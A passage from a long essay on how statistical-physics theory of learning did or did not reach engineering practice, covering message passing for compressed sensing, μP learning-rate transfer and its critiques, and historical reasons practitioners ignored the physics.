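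With the feedback removed, a single number describes the algorithm's progress. If σ² is the mean squared error of the estimate, the interference has variance σ²N/M, and the next error is

σ² → average of [ η(X + σ√(N/M) · Z) − X ]²,

where X is a random entry of the signal and Z is a standard Gaussian number. This recursion, called state evolution, plays the same role as the recursion for x in the (3,6) code. If the threshold is τ standard deviations of the interference, each round multiplies the squared error by at most

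(N/M) · { d(1 + τ²) + 2(1 − d)[ (1 + τ²)H(τ) − τφ(τ) ] },

where d = K/N, φ is the Gaussian density and H(τ) is again the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds τ. The algorithm recovers the signal if this factor is below 1.

With half as many measurements as entries, the best setting is τ = 0.88, and recovery works as long as fewer than 19.3% of the entries are nonzero. If 10% are nonzero, each round multiplies the squared error by at most 0.71, so 40 rounds reduce it at least a millionfold. An engineer can calculate τ from the number of measurements M and the number of entries N, without knowing how many entries are nonzero or how large they are.

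Donoho and colleagues tested the prediction on signals with 1,000 entries, using 50 random problems for each combination of sparsity and number of measurements. The line at which half the reconstructions succeeded matched the predicted line. In *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs* (2010), Bayati and Montanari then proved that state evolution holds for large matrices with independent Gaussian entries, using a technique Erwin Bolthausen had developed for spin glasses.

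Physicists could have had this algorithm twenty years earlier. Zdeborová (2018), in *Statistical Physics of Learning a Rule*, points out that Mézard wrote the corresponding equations for the perceptron in 1989 but did not use them as an algorithm. Others who iterated such equations often combined quantities from the wrong steps, and the iteration failed to converge.

### A measurement matrix that imitates crystal growth

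The standard method and AMP with the threshold η assume only that the signal is sparse. An algorithm that also models the sizes of the nonzero entries can reconstruct the signal from fewer measurements. The algorithm in *Statistical-physics-based reconstruction in compressed sensing* (Krzakala, Mézard and colleagues, 2011) does this by estimating the share of nonzero entries and their mean and variance as it runs. For a signal of 50,000 entries, of which 20,000 are nonzero and Gaussian, it needs about 29,500 measurements, compared with about 37,500 for the standard method and a theoretical minimum of about 20,000.

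Between 20,000 and 29,500 measurements, the problem has a hard phase like the binary perceptron's, in which the algorithm settles into a worse solution than the true signal. The researchers designed a matrix with a seed, by analogy with supercooled water, which freezes once a large enough crystal seed forms. They divided the signal into 20 blocks of 2,500 entries and took 2,500 measurements centered on the first block but only about 1,180 on each of the others. Each group of measurements also involved the neighboring blocks. The algorithm recovered the first block easily, and the solution then spread from block to block. After a little more than 300 rounds, the algorithm had recovered all 50,000 entries exactly from 25,000 measurements.

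The chained codes also inspired this design, and Kudekar and Henry Pfister had already tried similar matrices for compressed sensing in 2010. Krzakala and colleagues added the algorithm that could take full advantage of them. They also recovered two standard test images, whose nonzero entries are far from Gaussian, at lower measurement rates than the other methods needed.

The improvement from seeding depends on the kind of phase transition. Seeding does not help the standard method, and usually makes it slightly worse. *Probabilistic Reconstruction in Compressed Sensing* (2012) explains that the standard method's transition is continuous, so there is no better state that could spread from a seed. Performance also depends on the model of the signal. When the nonzero entries were all +1 or −1 but the algorithm modelled them as Gaussian, it did hardly better without seeding than the standard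 method, though seeding still brought it close to the minimum.

### When the matrix does not fit the theory

An engineer cannot always choose the entries of the matrix A. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, measures Fourier components of the image, and the engineer can choose only which components to measure. Donoho and colleagues found that randomly chosen Fourier components gave nearly the same limits as a Gaussian matrix. Other departures from the theory do much more harm. If the entries of A have a nonzero mean, or if its rows or columns are strongly correlated, AMP's errors can grow from round to round until the estimate is useless. The standard method may need more measurements for such a matrix, but a sound solver for it still converges.

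Researchers found several remedies. In 2014 Francesco Caltagirone, Krzakala and Zdeborová analyzed the failure for matrices with a nonzero mean and showed numerically that updating the entries one at a time instead of all at once restored convergence. Others subtracted the mean first or used damping, which moves the estimate only part of the way to its new value in each round. Damping can prevent divergence, but it slows the algorithm, and the simple recursion no longer predicts its progress.

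In 2016 Sundeep Rangan, Philip Schniter and Alyson Fletcher introduced vector AMP, which takes the singular values of the matrix into account. These values measure how much the matrix scales signals in different directions, and they can have almost any distribution. The new algorithm has its own exact recursion, but the theory still assumes that the directions are random. Vector AMP also takes more computation, because it requires decomposing the matrix first or solving a linear system in every round.

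In learning, the rows of the matrix are the training examples. If an engineer drew them at random to suit the theory, the network would no longer learn the task. Training a deep network also requires finding the weights of many layers at once. Gabrié and colleagues report that message passing has worked for networks with many layers when the weights are fixed and the input is unknown, but that attempts to train deep networks with it have been limited.

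## Setting the learning rate of a large network from a small one

A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest network only once, so it must choose the learning rate in advance. Under the usual conventions, a learning rate tuned on a small network may be wrong for a large one, because the best rate depends on the network's width, the number of units in each hidden layer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, found that the best rate shifted about tenfold in a simple image classifier as the width grew from 256 to 8,192. They also showed that it stays nearly constant under a set of rules called the maximal update parametrization, or μP. The rules come from the theory of infinitely wide networks, and they are the most cited example of engineers gaining control from modern deep learning theory.

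### Two infinite-width limits

In 1994 Radford Neal noticed that a very wide network with one hidden layer and random weights has Gaussian outputs, because each output is a sum of many independent terms. Ben Poole and colleagues in 2016 and Samuel Schoenholz and colleagues in 2017 used mean-field methods from physics to calculate how signals change as they pass through many layers. In a wide random network, the signal's strength in one layer determines its strength in the next, so a simple recursion gives its strength at every layer. If each rectified linear unit has n inputs and the weights have variance 1/n, every layer halves the signal's mean square, and after 50 layers about 10⁻¹⁵ of it is left. With a variance of 2/n, which engineers already used, the signal keeps its strength. Schoenholz and colleagues found that training worked only in networks shallow enough for signals to reach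 the last layer.

This theory describes networks before training. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler worked out how gradient descent changes them. The wider the network, the less each weight moves. These small movements still add up to change the output, but the hidden units keep almost exactly the values they had at the start. In the limit of infinite width, the network only fits a weighted sum of fixed features. Each weight has one feature, which is the rate at which the output changes with that weight. The neural tangent kernel is the sum of the products of two inputs' features. Training then amounts to a kernel method, and theorists can calculate the final predictions exactly if the loss is squared error.

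As Simon and colleagues describe, the kernel theory accurately predicts the test error of networks in this limit and reproduces double descent. But like the perceptron theory of 1990, it is exact for a system engineers did not build. Ordinary networks adapt their features to the data, so the theory often overestimates how many examples they need.

Also in 2018, several groups found a different limit for networks with one hidden layer. They divided the sum of the hidden units' outputs by n, rather than by √n as in the kernel limit. The output then starts near zero, and the weights have to move by an amount that does not shrink with width in order to fit the data, so the features change. Greg Yang, who had collaborated with Schoenholz, developed a general method for calculating such limits in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. In 2021 Yang and Edward Hu used it to extend the feature-learning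 limit to deep networks. The scaling rules that lead to this limit are called μP.

### How updates scale with width

Yang and Hu's toy example, a linear network with one input, is enough to derive the rules. Let the input be 1, so that hidden unit i has the value uᵢ and the output is f = Σ vᵢuᵢ. The correct output is 1 and the error is e = 1 − f. With learning rates η_u and η_v for the two layers, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

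uᵢ → uᵢ + η_u e vᵢ,  vᵢ → vᵢ + η_v e uᵢ,

and the output becomes

f + e (η_v Σuᵢ² + η_u Σvᵢ²) + η_u η_v e² f.

In the standard scheme, uᵢ starts with variance 1 and vᵢ with variance 1/n, so Σuᵢ² is about n and Σvᵢ² about 1. If both layers have the same learning rate η, the output changes by about η(n + 1)e. The best rate is therefore about 1/(n + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 hidden units and 0.0001 for 10,000. An engineer who used the narrow network's rate on the wide one would move the output about 99 times as far as it should go.

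Dividing the learning rate by the width prevents this, but then nearly all the correction comes from the output weights. With 10,000 hidden units, vᵢ is typically about 0.01, so uᵢ changes by only about a millionth and the features stay almost fixed, as in the kernel limit.

μP starts vᵢ with the smaller variance 1/n² and sets η_v = η/n and η_u = ηn. Now Σvᵢ² is about 1/n, so each layer changes the output by ηe, and the last term is negligible because f starts near zero. The best η is ½ at any width. Each uᵢ changes by about ½ in a typical case, whether the network has a hundred hidden units or a million.

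A sum of n unrelated terms grows as √n, while a sum of n correlated terms grows as n. Random initial weights are unrelated to a layer's inputs, but gradient descent computes its updates from those inputs, so the updates have to shrink faster with width than the initial weights do.

Engineers usually train language models with Adam, a form of gradient descent that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, regardless of the gradient's size. A hidden unit with n inputs can then change by n times the learning rate, so the rate has to fall as 1/n. The embedding, the first layer of a language model, looks up a separate list of weights for each token rather than summing over the width, so its rate can stay the same.

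| Weights | Initial variance | Learning rate, gradient descent | Learning rate, Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or embedding | constant | proportional to n | constant |
| Hidden | proportional to 1/n | constant | proportional to 1/n |
| Output | proportional to 1/n² | proportional to 1/n | proportional to 1/n |

To widen a network from 256 to 4,096, an engineer who uses Adam divides the learning rates of the hidden and output weights by 16 and keeps the embedding's rate the same. The output weights also start 16 times smaller, instead of the usual four times smaller. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also need a change in how they compare tokens. They multiply two lists of d numbers entry by entry, add the products, and normally divide the sum by √d, which suits unrelated lists. Training makes the lists correlated, so μP divides by d instead.

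Nobody has solved the infinite-width limit of a transformer trained on text, but engineers do not need the solution to use the scaling rules. The rules only ensure that the limit exists and that features change during training in that limit. They depend on the architecture, the optimizer and the random initial weights, all of which the engineer chooses. A communications engineer likewise chooses the random connections of an error-correcting code. Engineers find whatever depends on the data, such as the best value of η, by measuring it on the small network.

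### From 40 million parameters to 6.7 billion

Yang and colleagues tested the method on BERT-large, a language model with 350 million parameters. They tried 256 combinations of settings on a version with 13 million parameters. This search took about as much computation as training BERT-large once. With the best combination, BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for a well-tuned earlier version. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 86.3% to 87.0%. When they copied settings from the small model without μP, training diverged.

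The largest test in "Tensor Programs V" was a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other hyperparameters on a model of width 256, with about 40 million parameters, and used them for the large one. The tuning took 7% of the compute needed to train the large model. That model reached a validation loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a GPT-3 model of the same size retrained with the original settings. On the full set of tests, it was comparable to the original model with 13 billion parameters.

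Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with the learning rate, because the two models differed in other ways. The researchers had mistakenly given the retrained baseline an older form of attention than the new model used. They also trained the new model in 32-bit arithmetic after 16-bit runs kept diverging, while the baseline used 16 bits. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) later tested transfer more directly. It found that the best learning rate for a model with 0.24 billion parameters was also the best at 0.7, 2.27 and 8.02 billion under μP, but not under the standard scheme.

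### Deeper networks

These rules cover changes in width but not in the number of layers. In a transformer with L blocks, each block adds its output to a running total, which can grow too large. Theorists proposed dividing each block's output by √L or by L. Yang and three colleagues argued in the sixth Tensor Programs paper that √L works best in practice and that no choice makes settings truly transferable across depth.

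Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, tested both scalings in transformers with 2 to 128 layers and found that only dividing by L kept the best learning rate stable. According to their theory, the reason is similar to the one for width. With √L, the layers learn only features close to their linear approximation, so the network makes poor use of its depth. For models with about 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, dividing by L saved 11.8% of the computation compared with μP when each method used its best shape, and 34.4% when the models had 179 layers.

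The savings are largest for unusually deep networks. When Dey and colleagues trained each model on 20 tokens per parameter, the loss also depended much less on the exact learning rate than in their short runs. Simon and colleagues consider it unsettled which of the two depth limits is more important to study.

### Why a narrow network is wide enough

A result that holds in the limit of infinite width need not hold at a width of 256. Yang and colleagues pointed out that transfer is useful only if the small network is wide enough that its best learning rate no longer changes with width, but its loss still does. If the loss had also settled, there would be no reason to train the large network. They had no explanation for why such widths exist.

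In *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP*, Hayou (2025) proved that the best learning rate for linear networks of any depth converges to a nonzero value as the width n grows under μP, but not under the standard scheme. After one training step, the best rate's distance from this limit shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n.

Transfer is worthwhile only if the best learning rate converges fast enough as width grows, and Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how fast that is. Suppose that, at width n, the loss differs from its infinite-width value by about 1/n^a and the best learning rate differs from its own limit by about 1/n^b. Near its minimum the loss is roughly a quadratic function of the learning rate, so copying the rate from a network of width n to a much larger one raises the larger network's loss by about 1/n^(2b).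 For a large computing budget, tuning a small network is better than tuning the large one directly exactly when 2b is greater than a. If a and b are both 1, a network of width 256 has a loss on the order of 1/256 above the limit, but copying its learning rate adds an error on the order of only 1/65,000.

μP does not guarantee this condition. Ghosh and colleagues constructed a task on which the best rate for a two-layer network shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, so that tuning narrower networks gave the wrong answer. For language models they proposed that most of the fall in loss comes from a few directions in the space of weights, which behave almost identically at every width and determine the best learning rate. The remaining directions improve the loss as the network gets wider but hardly affect the best rate. Their measurements on transformers support this explanation, but it does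 not let an engineer predict from the task alone whether transfer will work.

Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) found in *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* that μP works partly for reasons outside its theory. The derivation assumes that updates stay strongly correlated with a layer's inputs while the weights themselves remain nearly uncorrelated with them. They measured both correlations in language models and found that these assumptions hold only briefly at the start of training. One reason is that the infinite-width theory assumes a width far larger than the batch, the set of examples that the optimizer averages over at each step. Their batches contained about a million tokens, while the layers had at most 6,144 inputs.

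Kosson and colleagues found that, for most of training, updates should have the same size relative to the weights at every width, whereas μP makes them smaller in wider networks. Engineers had already found by experiment that μP transfers learning rates well only with a particular form of weight decay, which happens to correct this problem. When μP divides the learning rate by 16, the engineer multiplies the weight-decay coefficient by 16. The weights then shrink until the relative size of the updates depends only on the product of the two settings, which is the same at every width. The lower learning rate therefore matters mainly early in training, when it acts like a warm-up, the usual initial period of lower learning rates. In some experiments, a suitable extra warm-up gave good transfer without μP, although μP was slightly more stable at high learning rates.

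In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) compared μP with a scheme in which every learning rate falls as 1/n, and tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between them. With Adam and weight decay, nearly all of μP's benefit came from not lowering the embedding layer's learning rate, a change an engineer could make in one line of code. The experiments used models with up to about a billion parameters, one data set, and a single run for each setting.

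### A fitted formula instead of a theory

Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found the learning rate by measurement alone. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory, they trained models with 0.55 to 3 billion parameters at several learning rates and fitted the best rate as

learning rate ∝ N^(−0.22) D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Ten times as much text thus calls for a rate about 2.2 times lower, a dependence that the original μP rules do not include.

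They then trained models with 4 and 12 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, once with the fitted rate and once with a version of μP extended to cover depth, weight decay and the amount of text. The fitted rate gave better results for both models. After a final stage of training on better data, the smaller model scored 43.5% on a broad exam when trained with the fitted rate and 42.2% when trained with μP.

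Zhou and colleagues also looked for the growth in internal signals that μP is meant to prevent, and did not find it. Their models normalize the lists of numbers that attention multiplies, as many recent transformers do. When the researchers removed this normalization, the signals grew with width as Yang and colleagues had described, so the normalization had already solved part of the problem. They also found no significant improvement from tuning the embedding's learning rate separately, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. The two groups used different architectures and scaling schemes, so an engineer with a new design would have to test which result applies.

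### Use at laboratories and Chan's objections

Kosson and colleagues list several models with published training methods that used variants of μP, including Cerebras-GPT, MiniCPM, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A. The evidence for the best-known commercial models is mostly indirect. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, configuration files for Grok-2 suggest that it used μP, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites the 2022 paper, which OpenAI staff helped write. DeepSeek instead fitted a formula for the learning rate of its first language models.

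In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan argued in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, that even μP owes little to deep learning theory. Chan wrote that one can find the rules by experiment or derive them from toy models, and that the engineers Chan had talked to had not found academic theory useful for large language models.

The first objection has considerable merit. The derivation above takes a few lines of algebra, and Zhou and colleagues did better with a fit. LeCun, Kanter and Solla's learning-rate rule of 1991 already had the 1/n form that μP gives to hidden layers trained with Adam. But an engineer can't work out what to keep constant from the toy model alone. Someone who only wanted to stop the output from blowing up could divide every learning rate by the width, and would get a network with frozen features. Researchers identified this mistake through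 the theory of the two limits, which also gave them a way to avoid it in any architecture. As for the engineers' verdict, the list of published models shows that some developers found the rules useful, though they didn't need to read the proofs to use them.

A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, Chan partly retracted the criticism. Chan had judged work on infinite width mainly by the kernel limit, and had thought of μP as the achievement of one brilliant person. After reading Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues, Chan recognized a tradition that had made "cumulative progress" and predictions that held up in practice. Chan still thought this work does not explain why networks with more weights than examples generalize, and agreed with a reader that μP by itself is not relevant to safety.

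## Why practitioners made little use of the theory

Several developers of language models adopted μP within a few years of its publication. Engineers did not take up the statistical physics of the 1990s in the same way, although they had plenty of chances to hear about it. Physicists presented much of their work, including the theory of weight decay and the exact equations for gradient descent, at NIPS (now NeurIPS), the main conference on neural networks. Some of these physicists worked at Bell Labs with the engineers who built digit recognizers.

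### The evidence of neglect

Practitioners had plenty of theory to use. In his review of Engel and Van den Broeck's textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Hertz (2002) credits Gardner and Derrida with making hundreds of further investigations possible. Hertz had taken part in this work and praised the insight it gave into learning, but he mentions no working network that anyone had improved with it.

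Martin and Mahoney recall that in the 1980s and 1990s statistical physics and VC theory both attracted much attention as ways to control generalization. Machine learning researchers then turned to support vector machines. When neural networks returned, most theorists in machine learning kept to the VC approach and ignored the physics. Martin and Mahoney had a motive to stress this neglect, because they wanted to revive the physics, but the misplaced credit for double descent supports their account.

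Citations are a poor measure of use, however. Engineers who subtract the mean from their inputs seldom cite the eigenvalue calculation by LeCun, Kanter and Solla. Bottou left MinOver out of his history of the support vector machine, although Guyon remembers it as one of her starting points. Uncredited use is plausible for simple advice such as subtracting the mean, but much less likely for Gardner's capacity formula or the equations for plateaus, which nobody could apply without looking them up.

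### Random inputs and shallow networks

In *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*, Zdeborová (2020) gives three reasons why the early work is not a theory of deep learning. The inputs had no structure, the networks had at most two layers, and physicists had not analyzed gradient-based training in closed form.

Two of these reasons do little to explain what engineers did in 1995. Many of the networks they used, like NetTalk, had only two layers of weights, so the theory's lack of deep networks would not have deterred them. Physicists also had exact equations for gradient descent by then, though only for networks that saw each example once.

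The random inputs were a more serious problem. Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, explains why they seemed natural to physicists. Nobody can list all the interactions in a piece of spin glass, but two samples of copper with 1% manganese have the same magnetic susceptibility, so a physicist can calculate it from the statistics of the interactions. An engineer usually has a single database, split into training and test sets. To apply the physics, someone has to invent a distribution that could have produced that database. The distribution must be simple enough for calculations but keep whatever makes the real data learnable.

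Handwritten digits have structure that independent random inputs lack. Each image in the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, but Mézard reports that the images occupy only about 15 dimensions. Researchers estimate this number from the distance between each image and its nearest neighbor, which shrinks as 1/P^(1/d) for P images in d dimensions. Having ten times as many images brings the nearest neighbor 14% closer in 15 dimensions, but would bring it only 0.3% closer if the images filled all 784. The eigenvalue distribution of the pixel correlations also has a few very large values and a long tail, unlike the one Krogh and Hertz used for random inputs.

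The teacher network, a model of how the labels arose, was as unfamiliar to engineers as the random inputs. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001) described "two cultures" of statistics. Some statisticians assume a model of how the data arose and derive conclusions from it, while others treat the process as unknown and judge a method by how well it predicts new data. Breiman estimated that only 2% of statisticians took the second approach, along with many people in other fields, and blamed the first for "irrelevant theory". Engineers who trained neural networks took the second approach, so they never needed a teacher network.

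Yet engineers did use results from models that were just as unrealistic. LeCun, Kanter and Solla assumed independent inputs and a single linear unit, and their advice to center the inputs was still good for photographs. Cortes and colleagues took the shape of their learning curves from calculations with random inputs, then measured the constants. But the load of 1.245 at which a binary perceptron's error drops to zero depends entirely on the assumed inputs and teacher. Unrealistic assumptions therefore explain why engineers did not use the physicists' numbers, but not why they took so few rules from the theory.

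### Thresholds without a way to locate them

Practitioners need quantities they can adjust to influence the result of training, which Martin and Mahoney call control parameters. Their examples include the amount of training data, the learning rate, the strength of a penalty and the number of training steps.

By this definition the load is a control parameter, since a builder can collect more examples or remove weights. So the physicists' calculations did involve at least one quantity that builders could change. But builders did not have the threshold for their particular data set.

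Coding engineers constantly used thresholds to compare designs. Someone designing an irregular code can change the share of bits that belong to three checks, recalculate the threshold, and keep the change if the code now tolerates more noise. Physicists could also compare networks by their thresholds, as Monasson and Zecchina did when they calculated how the capacity of a committee machine grows with the number of hidden units. But they calculated the capacity for random labels, which matters little for a practical task such as reading postal codes.

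A theory about the right setting can still be useless if the best value for that setting depends on something the builder cannot observe. Saad and Solla's learning-rate schedule, for example, depends on when the hidden units specialize.

Some statistical theory did reach users as a procedure. In *Can Statistical Theory Help Us Use Neural Networks Better*, Ripley (1997) applied ideas about model choice and Bayesian prediction to neural networks, and reported better solutions with less computation in two case studies. Two cases reported by an advocate are not strong evidence, but a builder can apply Bayesian prediction to any data by averaging the answers of many plausible networks. Physicists had calculated the advantage of such averaging exactly, but they mostly presented it as a property of an ideal student in a solvable model, where few builders would have looked for advice.

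### Experiments were usually cheaper

Practitioners could often find a good setting by trying a few values. In *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) call it folklore that a network's error on new examples falls early in training and later rises. The usual remedy, early stopping based on held-out examples, works for any network and any data and requires little besides those examples.

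Amari and colleagues calculated what share of the examples to hold back for deciding when to stop training. With a large training set and a network of m weights, the best share is about 1/√(2m), or 7% for 100 weights. A builder could use this formula without knowing the teacher, but holding back a tenth of the data would have worked almost as well for a network of that size. The theory also showed that early stopping gains little when examples are very plentiful, which is when the formula holds, so the exact share matters least in that case.

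Engineers could choose weight decay and measure learning curves by experiment just as easily. They were more willing to calculate when experiments were slow or expensive, as with the long training runs at Bell Labs and the largest language models. Error-correcting codes are an even clearer example. Suppose a code should fail on no more than one message in a billion. To see a hundred failures at that rate, an engineer would have to simulate about a hundred billion messages, then repeat the simulation for the next design. The recursion that gives the threshold takes a fraction of a second to run, although it does not give the failure rate of a short code.

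Centering takes almost no effort to try, so the difficulty of experiments does not explain its success. The eigenvalue calculation was still valuable because it suggested an experiment that engineers might not have thought of. The physicists missed their best opportunity to suggest another by not using Opper's curve to recommend trying networks with far more weights than examples.

### Replicas, proofs and the appeal of VC theory

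Replica calculations were also hard to trust. In 1975, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick submitted a paper that used replicas to solve their model of a spin glass, but the solution had an impossible negative entropy. According to *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique* (Charbonneau, 2022), David Thouless, who refereed the submission, objected that the model could not be exactly solvable because the answer was wrong. He suspected a mistake in the calculation, but the calculation was correct and the error came from assuming replica symmetry.

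Dropping that assumption left infinitely many alternatives, and Michael Moore, a physicist who often talked to Thouless at the time, recalls him asking how anyone could find the right one. Parisi found it a few years later, and mathematicians eventually proved it correct for this model. But if leading physicists had such trouble telling a correct replica calculation from a wrong one, a computer scientist could hardly check one. Haussler and colleagues therefore kept the method out of their theory of learning curves. They accepted that it gives exact results "when used correctly", but noted that nobody had justified its exchange of limits.

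Martin and Mahoney write that machine learning theorists passed over the physics partly because of the method's reputation, its strong assumptions about data, its technical difficulty, and its use of an unfamiliar limit in which the numbers of examples and weights grow together.

These reasons apply to theorists more than to engineers. Engineers trained networks by backpropagation without any guarantee that it would find a good solution, and they used μP years before Hayou proved that learning rates transfer in even the simple case of linear networks. Proofs did not bring the physics new users either. Engineers still ignored Gardner's capacity formula after Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved it in 2003.

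Besides proofs, VC theory offered a procedure for choosing a model, which Vapnik called structural risk minimization. A practitioner orders families of classifiers by VC dimension and trains one classifier from each. The practitioner then adds the theory's bound on the gap between training and test error to each training error, and chooses the classifier with the lowest total.

Suppose a builder with 10,000 examples is comparing two perceptrons. One has 100 weights and a training error of 12%, and the other has 400 weights and a training error of 4%. The standard bound adds 25 percentage points for the first and 44 for the second, giving totals of 37% and 48%, so the procedure selects the smaller perceptron. These totals are poor predictions, and the ranking may be wrong too. If the true gaps between training and test error were a tenth as large as the bounds, the test errors would be 14.5%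 and 8.4%, and the larger perceptron would be better.

The bounds are useless as predictions for large networks. *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 forum post, points out that if the bounds were nearly tight, even a network with 100,000 parameters should fail on new data. Still, a builder could follow the whole procedure without knowing the distribution of the inputs or the rule behind the labels. VC theory was also convenient because, according to Martin and Mahoney, it let researchers separate the question of how to find the best classifier in a family from that of how well it will generalize. In neural networks, however, the training method affects generalization.

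Accuracy was probably not what users wanted most from a theory. VC theory dominated theoretical work, but its success in practice is easy to exaggerate. Most people who had to choose between two networks compared them on held-out data, and support vector machines spread largely because they classified well and were easy to train.

### A workshop for new techniques

Many of the physicists were not trying to help engineers. In their 1993 survey of the field, Watkin, Rau and Biehl described learning theory as a "workshop" for developing new exact techniques. It succeeded by that standard. Hertz recommended the 2001 textbook to readers who wanted to apply the methods to other problems, and named error-correcting codes and hard optimization problems as current examples. Mézard and others later used the same methods to design measurements for compressed sensing.

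Sara Solla's work had more influence on engineering when the problem came from practice, though the comparison is rough. At Bell Labs, Solla, LeCun and Kanter asked why real networks trained slowly, and their answer led to advice that engineers still follow. A few years later Solla and Saad solved the soft committee machine, a model that physicists were already studying, and engineers made little use of the result. The choice of problem may not explain the whole difference, because the eigenvalues of a linear unit are also much easier to calculate than the dynamics of a two-layer network. Engineers also found MinOver useful, even though it came from a physicists' problem.

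### Breiman's questions and the alchemy dispute

In a 1995 essay written after refereeing papers for NIPS, Breiman noted that the papers contained more and more mathematics. Breiman thought that mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning. Statisticians had already seen bursts of theoretical activity that had no effect on their daily practice.

Breiman wanted more scientific inquiry, by which he meant simulations, comparisons of methods, rough mathematical arguments and simplified analogies. He gave the Ising model of a magnet as an example of a useful analogy, so he did not object to the physicists' style of work. He asked why networks with very many parameters do not overfit, what their effective number of parameters is, why backpropagation does not get stuck in poor solutions, and when to stop training.

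Physicists had partly answered the first question with Opper's curve and the last with Krogh and Hertz's account of early stopping. But these answers came from linear models, and Breiman was asking about the networks people used. Zdeborová repeated the first three questions in 2020 and considered them still open. The first had become famous by then. According to *Why Don't Today's Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data*, a Communications of the ACM commentary on the random-label experiments of Zhang and colleagues, it has come to motivate the theory of deep learning.

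The argument about theory resumed in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of the University of California, Berkeley, received an award at NIPS for a paper they had published ten years earlier. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because it produced useful results by methods that nobody understood.

Yann LeCun objected the same week in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine preceded thermodynamics and radio preceded information theory. He thought theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complex one only when it has practical importance. He compared researchers who use only methods with a good theory to someone who looks for lost car keys under a street light, knowing the keys are somewhere else.

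Error-correcting codes do not fit LeCun's pattern very well. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 how much noise a code can tolerate, decades before anyone could build codes that came close to the limit. Engineers then used calculations to design such codes. LeCun's own work on centering is also an exception, because an explanation of slow training led to new methods.

Rahimi and Recht (2017) wrote in *An Addendum to Alchemy* that rigor mainly meant better experiments, like the controlled ones physicists use to explain a complex system. They were not asking for more theorems, and Rahimi added in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help" and that the real problem was teaching. Newcomers had to learn from descriptions of entire models because nobody had explained the parts with simple experiments and simple theorems.

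The addendum also describes an obstacle to any theory of only one part of a system. A theorist who improves the training method without considering the network's design can make the whole system worse. Engineers adjust the design until gradient descent trains the network well, so a method that reduces the training error faster may give a worse test error because nobody designed the network for it.

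François Chollet, also at Google, complained that people relied on "folklore and magic spells" and chose methods for tuning learning rates without knowing why one worked better than another. In the same Science article, quoted in Bownds (2018), Recht recommended borrowing the use of small toy problems from physics. μP, whose rules follow from such a toy problem, later partly addressed Chollet's complaint.

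Physicists had been solving toy problems since the 1980s, but their explanations were hard to follow. Hertz called the clarity of Engel and Van den Broeck's book "miraculous" given how technical the calculations are. The book came out in 2001, after most of the engineers who might have read it had moved on to other methods. Zdeborová thinks that even in 2020, too few researchers ran experiments simply to understand networks or built approximate theories to explain the results, while learning theorists insisted on full proofs and engineers tried to lower the test error.

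### The decline of neural networks

LeCun wrote that machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because they wanted guarantees and nobody could prove that training would converge. He had worked on neural networks throughout that period, so he was not neutral. Researchers also had a sensible reason to use support vector machines, which performed well on the small data sets of the time.

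The decline of neural networks helps explain why people forgot the physics. A student who entered machine learning in 2000 learned about kernels and had little reason to read about committee machines. But the decline cannot explain why engineers made so little use of the theory in the early 1990s, when neural networks were popular and the physicists were at their most productive.

Physicists also turned to support vector machines as these became popular. In 1999 Rainer Dietrich, Manfred Opper and Haim Sompolinsky used the replica method to calculate learning curves for them, but users continued to choose kernels by testing them on held-out data.

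Gallager's codes had been out of fashion for even longer, but engineers began using the theory soon after computers became fast enough to decode them. When neural networks became popular again after 2012, engineers did not return to the exact learning curves, which still required a teacher.

### The cases compared

| Case | Did the assumed data match practice? | Was there a setting to change? | Was it cheaper than trial? | Did engineers use it? |
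|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage capacity of the perceptron | No | Number of weights | No | Rarely |
| Learning curves with a teacher | No | Number of examples | No | Rarely |
| Peak in test error and weight decay | Only roughly | Weight decay, network size | No | Weight decay, but not the formula |
| Dynamics of two-layer networks | No | Learning rate | No, because it required a teacher | Rarely |
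| Margins, centering and extrapolated curves | No, but the methods worked on real data | Training method, input means, choice of design | Yes for long training runs | Yes |
| Codes and compressed sensing | Yes for codes, partly for sensing | Connections, measurements, algorithm settings | Yes | Codes widely, message passing for sensing less |
| μP | The rules hardly depend on the data | Learning rates, initial weights | Yes for large models | Yes, at some laboratories |

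The last two columns match most closely, because engineers mostly used results that saved them expensive experiments. The main exception is centering, which they used even though it was cheap to test once someone had suggested it. The match between assumed and real data explains less, since engineers used margins, centering and μP without a realistic model of the data. Every case has a setting that a builder could change, so having one does not explain which results engineers used.

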